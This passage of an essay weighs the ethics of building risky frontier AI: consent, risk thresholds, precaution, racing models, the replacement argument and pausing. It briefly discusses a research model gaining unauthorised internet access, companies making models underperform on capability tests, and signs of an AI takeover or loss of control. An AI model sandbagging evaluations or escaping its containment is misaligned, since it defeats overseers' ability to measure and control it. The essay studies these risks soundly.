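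Decker is right that a blanket ban on risking other people's lives is untenable, but his second claim doesn't follow. Someone can care, as Hansson does, about the size of a risk and also about who bears it, who profits and whether anyone asked the people at risk.

The objection has some force because traffic is dangerous. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads in a typical recent year, or roughly 1 in 8,500. If only each person's own chance of death mattered, a society that accepts this risk should also accept a 1 in 8,500 chance every year that AI kills everyone. A one-time 2% risk of extinction would equal the risk from about 170 years of American traffic.

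But AI would put everyone at risk at once. The hundreds of millions of Americans who survive a year of road deaths can raise the orphans and redesign the junctions, but an extinction would leave nobody to recover. Someone who thinks that difference matters can accept the risk of road deaths and still reject the risk from AI.

People's inability to opt out of the risk from AI also matters, though less than it first seems, because nobody can completely avoid the risk from traffic either. Even pedestrians get hit by cars. But people can reduce that risk by moving to a quieter street, driving less or voting for a lower speed limit, and the law requires drivers to have a licence and insurance. Someone who objects to a new AI model can refuse to use it, but that won't protect them if it kills everyone.

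Neither feature makes an act wrong if the risk is small enough. An infected child who starts a pandemic also endangers everyone at once, and nobody can opt out. Häggström accepts that crossing a street could set off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. People may impose risks like these because the risks are minuscule and nobody could live without imposing them. Decker's objection therefore helps an AI developer only if the developer's risk is also tiny, or if nobody could reasonably avoid imposing it.

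Decker also argues that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Many people might. But a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery risks only her own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused.

### What consent would require

A surgeon has to explain the risks of an operation and get the patient's informed consent. Häggström concluded that the same rule could not apply to AI, because almost no large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto. If only one person in a million objected to a new model, there would still be 8,000 vetoes. The rule would also let any resident stop the neighbours from driving or from heating their house with coal, and the neighbours could do the same in return. Hansson calls this "a society of stalemates". He also argues that anything weaker than a veto shouldn't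 be called informed consent, because it leaves people unable to opt out.

Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know what position they would have in society. John Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst-off members do best. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest expected well-being. A release that would probably help billions of people but might kill everyone would do badly on Rawls's rule and could do well on Harsanyi's, so asking what people would agree to doesn't settle the dispute.

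Häggström wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, rather than a veto for everyone. People would give this consent in elections where AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it. He thinks companies need democratic consent even if no catastrophe happens, because successful AI would still disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

No institution could hold such a vote. American voters can elect a government that regulates American companies, but a clinical officer in Nairobi faces the same risk of extinction and cannot vote there. A majority would also be deciding for a minority who might die. Democracies already do this, for instance when they approve a dam above a town whose residents oppose it, but those residents can claim compensation and a later government can drain the reservoir. Neither remedy would be possible after an extinction,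 which is a reason to require more than a bare majority.

Signing up for a chatbot doesn't show that a person accepts a risk of extinction from its successors, so a company can't treat its hundreds of millions of users as having consented to that risk. People who never signed up face it too. Voting on every release would be impractical, but people could vote on the rules that releases must meet, as they do indirectly for medicines and aircraft.

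### What risk the public would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes one of the few surveys that have asked people to put a number on the risk. Half of the 933 Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty percent supported a 10-year delay in advanced AI that would reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and most supported even a 50-year delay.

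These answers are far more cautious than Bostrom's simplest calculation, which would justify a risk of up to one in three for the extra 20 years alone. The survey therefore supports Häggström's guess that ordinary people would reject Bostrom's gamble, but it also suggests that the public is divided, since the other half didn't rule out a 1% risk. Supporting a delay in a survey also required no sacrifice, whereas a real delay might postpone a treatment that some respondents would later need.

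American polls have mostly been about speed. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults from September, 30% chose the strictest of four options for US companies, which was to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% wanted companies to slow down. In the same poll, 86% favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

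Opinion is more evenly split when the question mentions something people could lose. Public First ran an online poll of Americans for the news site Politico from September 13 to 15. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI systems safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. In the same poll, 48% favoured a pause in building more advanced systems, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits.

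These polls followed alarming news about AI agents, and opinions might change when the news does. Many people also haven't thought much about the subject. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports an early-summer poll of 3,008 registered American voters. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Many of the 27% either didn't quite mean it or didn't think voting could help. Either way, they haven't given the informed consent that Häggström wants.

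Still, the polls give companies no reason to assume the public agrees with them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% for public consultation because it found no evidence that the developer had asked people what level of risk they would accept.

### From 2% to one in a billion

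If individual consent is impossible, a society might instead set a maximum risk that no developer may exceed. The best-known figure in the AI debate is Aaronson's 2%, which he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström applies it to AI development as a whole, which might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson originally defined it more narrowly in 2023, as the highest chance of an existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as how gravity works at the quantum level. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

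The 2% figure is the risk Aaronson would personally accept, and it doesn't work well as a public rule. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. If Aaronson would accept 2% and his neighbour would accept no risk, they can't each have the level they prefer, because the same catastrophe would kill them both. The problem is worse if each company applies the 2% to each release, since the risks add up.

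A limit can also be applied only once someone has estimated the risk. One commenter told Aaronson that nobody could reasonably put the chance of disaster below 30%, which would rule out further development by Aaronson's own standard. Aaronson addressed the wider worry in a later post, *AI safety: what should actually be done now?* He agreed that a pause would be urgent if the assumptions of the people most worried about alignment were right, but he didn't yet share them. Häggström won't state his own limit, but he puts the present risk in double-digit percentages and says this is far above his limit.

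Other industries use much lower limits, although they measure different things.

| Source of the limit | Level | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Design rules for large aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | One kind of failure that would destroy the aircraft |
| Common proposals for lethal risks | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | The death of an exposed person |
| US guideline for nuclear reactors | 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year | Severe damage to the core, which the containment building may still confine |
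| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 1 in 50 | An existential catastrophe |

Hansson reviewed proposed limits on lethal risks and found hardly any above 1 in 10,000. He stresses that they show what people have accepted, which isn't always what they ought to accept. The Australians seem to want something similar for AI, since 94% said it should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, and calculates from expert forecasts that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. That calculation treats one uncertain catastrophe like a steady series of plane crashes, so the multiple should not be taken too literally. But a 2% risk would far exceed aviation's limits on any reasonable conversion.

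AI developers couldn't adopt the aviation figure, because they have no way to show that they meet it. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure. Engineers can often do this for a valve, or work out the figure from the known failure rates of its parts. Nobody can run three million trials of a superintelligence, and even one failure could be too many. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) want developers to adapt the methods of older high-risk industries, and complain that current assessments often rely on selective tests and undocumented assumptions. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) write that it remains unclear which thresholds are appropriate.

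Engineers also guard against dangers they can't measure by leaving a margin. They commonly build a bridge to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect, partly to protect it from things they haven't thought of. Hansson recommends a similar margin for chemicals. Studies of human health often can't detect an increase of less than about 1 in 100 in the lifetime risk of a common fatal disease, but people worry about risks of 1 in 100,000. A regulator can protect people from these smaller risks by allowing only a thousandth of the dose at which harm becomes detectable. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to stop well short of the capability at which tests first show serious danger. This would work only if the danger grew gradually enough as capability increased.

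### Precaution and the burden of proof

When the probabilities are unknown, people often appeal to the precautionary principle. The version in international law is fairly modest. It lets governments act against a danger to health or the environment before it is proven, if there is good scientific reason to suspect it. The break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents at Anthropic arguably give that much reason for suspicion about AI. But this version only permits governments to act and doesn't determine whether they should require tests, slow development or ban it.

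A stronger rule is maximin, which tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Applied to everything, it would be absurd, because the worst case of leaving the house is death. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), therefore limits it with conditions that he takes largely from Rawls:

1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
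2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

AI development meets some of these conditions better than others. The probabilities are unreliable, as the spread of expert estimates shows, and extinction is unacceptable. Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether it is a realistic outcome. The second condition is the most doubtful, because a comfortable person might care little about becoming richer, but someone with a fatal disease cares enormously about a cure. Gardiner's argument is therefore stronger against a risky system that mainly brings wealth than against one that would save many lives. The same pattern appears in Jones's models.

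The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that inaction carries risks too. He argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle would forbid both a new technology and a ban on it, because either might do harm. Aaronson gives the example of activists in the 1970s and 1980s who opposed nuclear power because they feared meltdowns and weapons. He thinks the result was more fossil fuel use and a worse climate. Without advanced AI, people might likewise fail to stop an engineered pandemic. If the worst case is extinction whether or not development continues, maximin gives no reason to prefer either course.

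This is a good objection to stopping AI forever, but a weaker one to delaying it by a year or two. Such a delay is unlikely to cause extinction unless another danger strikes in that time and only the postponed system could have prevented it. The delay could still lead to many deaths, which a fair comparison has to count.

The precautionary principle can also assign the burden of proof. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, says it requires developers of general AI to show that the risks are manageable, but doesn't prohibit the technology. Häggström agrees and wants developers to show this before deployment. Aaronson leaned the other way in 2023, noting that ChatGPT had a hundred million users and, as far as he knew, had killed nobody. He asked by what right anyone would now take it away. He also worried that constant warnings about minor faults would teach the public to ignore warnings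 about serious ones.

Hansson shows why the standard of proof should depend on the stakes. If he checked a revolver and found it empty, he would say he knows it is unloaded. But he would still refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger, and refusing would not be irrational. Aaronson's test was reasonable for a chatbot that could do little harm. A more capable system needs better evidence, even if its developer is just as confident.

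If the standard is too high, however, it amounts to a ban, since nobody can prove that a complicated system will never fail. A workable rule would state what level of risk the developer must rule out and let someone independent judge the evidence. It would also have to apply before release because, as Häggström points out, a company can't test a model without giving its own staff access to it, and a model that is good at manipulation may already put them at risk.

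### The calculation about the atmosphere

Scientists faced a similar question in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction could spread around the world. This would require the fusion to produce energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation, and Hans Bethe calculated that it would not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reached the same conclusion in a longer report, but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

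Häggström quotes this sentence and says the Manhattan Project went ahead in July 1945 even though the matter was inconclusive. But the report is dated 1946, so nobody could have read that warning before the test. The project's leaders relied on earlier calculations, which had persuaded most of the physicists.

One of those leaders, Arthur Compton, told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. It was more than 6,000 times stricter than Aaronson's 2%. Bethe denied that there had been any such chance, because he thought the calculation showed that ignition was impossible.

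The project was secret, so nobody outside it could consent or object. The physicists checked beforehand whether the air could catch fire and had a good argument that it couldn't, which is a better defence of their decision to go ahead than the fact that it didn't. A good outcome doesn't settle whether a decision was right. An engineer who sends a heavy lorry over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse has acted wrongly even if the lorry gets across.

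Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet capable of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but that more research was needed to understand these risks fully. OpenAI released the model anyway, and GPT-4 did neither of those things on any dangerous scale. The wording of the two reports is similar, but the evidence behind them is different. The physicists could show that the air would always lose more energy than fusion produced, while OpenAI had test results from one model. To match the physicists, a developer would need to explain from the way a system works why it could not take control, because tests show only that it didn't do so while someone was checking.

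## The argument that someone else will build it

A developer that can't explain why its system would be safe may still decide to build it, because it expects a less careful rival to build one anyway. Many people who accept the dangers of AI give this reason for taking the next step. The replacement argument runs:

1. Someone will reach the endpoint whether or not a careful developer takes part.
2. The outcome will be safer if a careful developer takes part.
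3. So a careful developer should take part.

If this argument is sound, a developer can be right to build a system that it considers far too dangerous. Suppose its own system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's 20%, and one of the two will certainly come first. Everyone is then safer if the developer wins. In Häggström's taxi analogy, a sober driver takes the wheel because a drunk would otherwise drive at the drawbridge. The passengers would still prefer to stay parked, so they would want to know whether the drunk would in fact set off, and whether the sober driver's presence makes the drunk go faster.

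### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

In his November essay, Amodei says a version of this argument led to the founding of Anthropic. He thought a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry, not just from its own models. Other companies could adopt the safety methods it published. Its responsible practices would attract talented people, which would push rivals to adopt similar practices, and its published risk analyses would help the public oversee the industry. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

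Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Anthropic also volunteered to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps for the industry. The accord might have done so anyway, but this is the kind of effect Amodei predicts. Much of the public evidence about misbehaving models also comes from Anthropic's disclosures, which a company outside the frontier could not have made.

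Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The fear of authoritarian states is serious because a ruler with an obedient army of drones would be dangerous even if every engineer had worked carefully.

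He also admits to a tension in the Race to the Top strategy. A leading company can do more to pull others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He thinks its record supports the strategy overall.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to improve safety practices and one to reach superintelligence, and encourages its rivals in both. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could keep some of its good influence while doing less to speed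 up the field.

### When a careful entrant raises the risk

An invented example shows what the two sides would have to measure. Several careless companies are on course to build superintelligence in eight years. If they built it today, the risk of catastrophe would be 50%. Safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, so after eight years it is 50% × 0.9^8, or 21.5%.

A careful company now joins them. At any given time, its system would be half as dangerous as a rival's. But its products attract investment and push the others to hurry, so the first superintelligence arrives sooner and safety researchers have less time. The table shows the total risk if only the first system matters.

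| Years of safety work lost | Careful company has a 1 in 3 chance of being first | 1 in 2 | 2 in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9% | 17.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 19.9% | 17.7% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 22.1% | 19.7% |

If the company costs the world three years and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the total risk rises from 21.5% to 24.6%, although its own system is twice as safe as anyone else's. In general, joining raises the total risk when

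(1 − r)^k < 1 − qc

where r is the proportion by which safety research lowers the risk each year, k is the number of years lost, q is the company's chance of being first and c is the proportion by which its system is safer. The initial risk drops out, so people can agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and still disagree about whether a careful company should help to build it. With a one-in-three chance of being first, the company does more harm than good if it costs more than about 1.7 years. If safety research lowered the risk by only 5% a year, it could cost about 3.6 years before the total rose, because each lost year would matter less.

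The example so far omits the Race to the Top. If the careful company also persuades its rivals to adopt better methods, it can do good without winning. In the case where the risk rose to 24.6%, rivals would have to become about 16% less dangerous to offset that increase. Amodei could reasonably believe that Anthropic has achieved this, and Mowshowitz could reasonably doubt it. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. Amodei argues that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago, which would mean that some of the acceleration makes up for the risk it adds.

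The example also assumes that a carefully built system replaces a carelessly built one. If every completed system could cause a catastrophe, another one might only add to the danger. If two companies' systems each carry an independent 20% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 36%. A third company whose system carries a 10% risk raises the total to about 42%, unless it drives one of the others out or makes their systems safer.

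### What racing models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

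A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if that figure is negative. Each extra team makes the race more dangerous because a team with a smaller chance of winning has less to lose by making its own victory riskier. The next table applies the model's formulas to teams with full enmity (e = 1), where differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution (μ = 2).

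| What each team knows | Disaster risk with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race tends to be more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. A leader that knows it is far ahead, however, can be fully careful. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough to winning, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

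In the model, reducing enmity always lowers the risk. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 among five teams that know nothing, the risk drops from 60% to 20%. This is a problem for the replacement argument, because a developer that joins the race out of fear of its rivals starts with high enmity. The worse it thinks a rival's victory would be, the more risk it will accept to prevent one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the same worry to governments, whose officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The fear could still be justified. Enmity is an input to the model, so the model can't be used to judge whether an authoritarian victory would be as bad as a disaster.

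*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to be worse than if nobody built the system. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

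The same model partly supports the case for careful entrants. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. A cautious public project can also improve the outcome under some conditions. But in both cases the benefit depends on competitors being able to rely on that caution, and a private company that needs to keep its lead may find it hard to promise.

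Other assumptions give a less encouraging answer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that share the risk of catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize. In the main scenario, a small slowdown by one company doesn't change its rivals' speed. The rivals would slow down slightly if the prize were larger relative to the rest of their business, and speed up if it were smaller. The number of companies matters more. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 75% with three equally careful ones. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the real danger.

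Falling behind also made people less careful in a laboratory race where they chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). Each player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk, whereas a catastrophe would hit everyone.

### Whether the others would go ahead anyway

The first premise, that someone will build the system regardless, may be true only because developers believe it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

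When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is high enough, racing forever no longer serves their interests, and they can hold back without a government forcing them to. In between, either outcome is stable because each firm does what it expects the other to do. A chief executive in that middle range who says "they'll build it anyway" could be right, but saying so would also help make it true.

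In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain themselves under conditions where those in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would race, largely because they can observe and respond to each other. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals can increase the danger, because teams choose their level of safety only once and can't answer a rival's restraint with their own. Real companies can respond to each other, but they also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and one that thinks the risk is low has little reason to hold back.

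In July, employees of these companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that gives some evidence of what they would prefer. It warned that AI capabilities might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the first signatures on July 28, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and, according to the blogger Simon Willison, Amodei himself.

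The letter accepts part of the replacement argument. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier. But that makes the race a coordination problem, which people might solve. For Anthropic, the "someone else" who would build superintelligence includes OpenAI and Google, many of whose employees were asking for a way not to have to rush. RAND, a research organisation, reached a similar conclusion with its own model, in which incentives favour acceleration until countries have a way to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

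The letter is much weaker evidence of what the companies would do. Its signatories asked for the option to slow down, not for a halt, and signing required little of them. Companies can also have selfish reasons to want rules that bind everyone. Bueno de Mesquita points out that common limits would free them from the pressure to sacrifice safety, and other critics warn that regulation could protect the leading companies from competition. IFP, a US think tank, found empirical support for the claim that companies are moving towards automating AI research, but noted that the letter offered no specific justification for its claims.

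The letter also comes from employees of leading AI companies and says nothing about what China's government would do. Amodei's critics disagree about how much this matters. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the United States and China are not in a race and that one would not be worth running. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project takes the rivalry more seriously. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is far too short to allow this without an agreement. He would therefore pause first, negotiate, and resume development, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

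Lifland accepts the replacement argument as a last resort, after someone has tested its first premise. Amodei also wants talks with China, but rejects a pause while they take place. His position is safer if the talks would fail, because the United States would have kept its full lead. But if a short pause would make an agreement more likely without letting China overtake, Lifland's position is safer.

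### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Even if both premises are true, some people think it is wrong to help build something terrible. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says that if he refuses, somebody else will do it. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas chamber attendant could give the same excuse, since someone else could always be found for those jobs too.

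Glover nevertheless judges actions by their consequences, so he accepts that the excuse would work if the scientist's choice made no difference, but he thinks it usually does. The scientist could instead do useful research, which his replacement might not have done. Refusing on principle might also influence colleagues, and it would leave him free to campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job while disapproving of it, he may slowly lose his self-respect or get used to deceiving himself. But Glover admits that a scientist with no influence, a large family to support and no other prospect of work might be justified in accepting.

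Small contributions count as well. In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, if 100 companies and investors each brought superintelligence forward by one week, none of them could say they had made no difference, because together they would have taken away almost two years of time for safety work.

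Another reply is that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's statement that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a related idea with the story of a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. The soldiers offer to free 19 if he shoots one himself. Williams argued only that it isn't obvious the traveller should agree, because a person's moral feelings are part of who he is. Glover answers that refusing in order to keep one's hands clean harms other people, in this case the 19 who could have been saved.

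Amodei's argument is closer to the traveller's case than the chemist's, because he claims that Anthropic makes the outcome better, not merely that it makes no difference. But the traveller knows exactly how many people he will save, while a careful AI company has to guess how much good it does. The company may also speed up other AI companies by joining them, whereas the traveller's agreement doesn't encourage the soldiers to take more prisoners. Someone who thinks the traveller should shoot can therefore still think the company shouldn't join.

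The argument also raises a question of fairness. Glover thinks that a person who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others, because they have to push harder, but that someone who skips an unnecessary vote wrongs nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, objects that people who care about fairness think it is wrong to leave one's share to others even when this adds nothing to their burden. In AI, it would add to their burden. If several companies agreed to hold back and one carried on, the rest would lose customers and investment to it, as well as much of the safety they had held back to achieve.

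### When the original reason has gone

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he thought Germany might build an atomic bomb, though he never intended anyone to use the one he was helping to build. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him as saying he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using an atomic bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate.

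In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes how this reason ceased to apply. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he was the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

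Many of his colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, so he later asked why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Those who expected to save lives had found a new reason to continue that deserved an answer, but the rest stayed largely because they were already working on the project.

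Rotblat's departure didn't stop the bomb, which the project tested seven months later. It also had little chance of producing the side effects Glover hoped for, because security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They had accused him of spying, on evidence he was able to refute. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. An employee who leaves an AI company today can usually say more, so a public resignation might influence others in a way Rotblat's could not.

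The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Germany had given up, whereas Chinese developers have not. But Rotblat's story is a reason to keep checking the facts about a rival after joining the race. It also shows how hard it can be to keep a promise like Amodei's, to stop if Anthropic's beliefs change. Häggström suspects that ambition and a desire for glory push Amodei to press ahead. Outsiders can't know his motives, but anyone who has spent years building a company would find it hard to conclude that it should stop. Anthropic could make the promise more credible by stating in advance what evidence would change its mind, and by letting outsiders judge whether that evidence had appeared. Rotblat didn't fully trust his own judgement, and wrote forty years after he left that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

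## Slowing down or stopping partway

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once his reason for joining no longer applied, but the project carried on. If AI developers could all take the beneficial steps and stop before the dangerous one, much of the dilemma would disappear. People could keep the cancer screening and the driverless cars without weighing them against extinction. But developers would have to recognise a warning in time and be able to halt. If they meant to continue later, they would also need to use the pause well.

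### Recognising when to stop

Someone at the ninth step of the ten-step path has seen only successes, so a stopping rule needs a sign that appears before any disaster. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August, suggests one. The group is confident that companies should slow down sharply once AI reaches roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for reaching that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

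The milestone is easier to describe than to recognise. The group warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has passed the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. A company that wanted to avoid restrictions could also make its models do badly on tests of research ability. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this, for instance by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks.

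The danger might also grow too quickly for people to respond. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models the period after that milestone. In the model, development at full speed lasts 18 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The monthly risk stays below the limit Gan considers until 13 months have passed, so a company that waited for the risk to cross that limit would have only five months left.

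Some signs of an AI takeover would come too late to help. If people define a takeover as the death of more than a billion people, they may have lost the power to intervene long before that happens. The AI Futures Project prefers earlier signs, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre. But control has already failed by then, so a rule for stopping has to use an even earlier sign.

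### Being able to halt

OpenAI has shown that a company can pause some of its work for a short time. On August 18, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

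OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These measures partly address the complaint that rules about deployment come too late.

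The September pause had a visible cause and a repair that could end it. Pausing out of concern that the next model might be too capable would be harder, because nobody would know what repair to wait for and rivals could use the time to catch up. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

The US government has so far left such decisions to the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports on the White House accord of September 29, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. They agreed to four layers of checks:

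1. Controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that tests whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

These checks could help a company notice a warning sign, and the directors could insist on a pause. But the accord sets no level of risk or capability at which a company must stop. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although it states that laws may eventually make sense. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

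### A use for the time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to learn much from and nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He now wants time to study models' faults, improve alignment and let outside evaluators check the results. He also wants society to have longer to debate how to use AI.

He may be right about alignment research, but some preparation didn't need strong models. In 2023 governments could have trained auditors, written laws and worked out how to track advanced chips. The AI Futures Project similarly argues for starting with a small slowdown now, because officials who have run one will be better at running a severe one. It suggests a trial in which companies devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to safety research.

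Amodei's reasoning also doesn't establish when to slow down. Next year's models will be more informative to study than this year's, so a company could always find a reason to wait for them before slowing down. They will also be more dangerous, and at some point the danger of building them will exceed the value of studying them.

### When delay makes people safer

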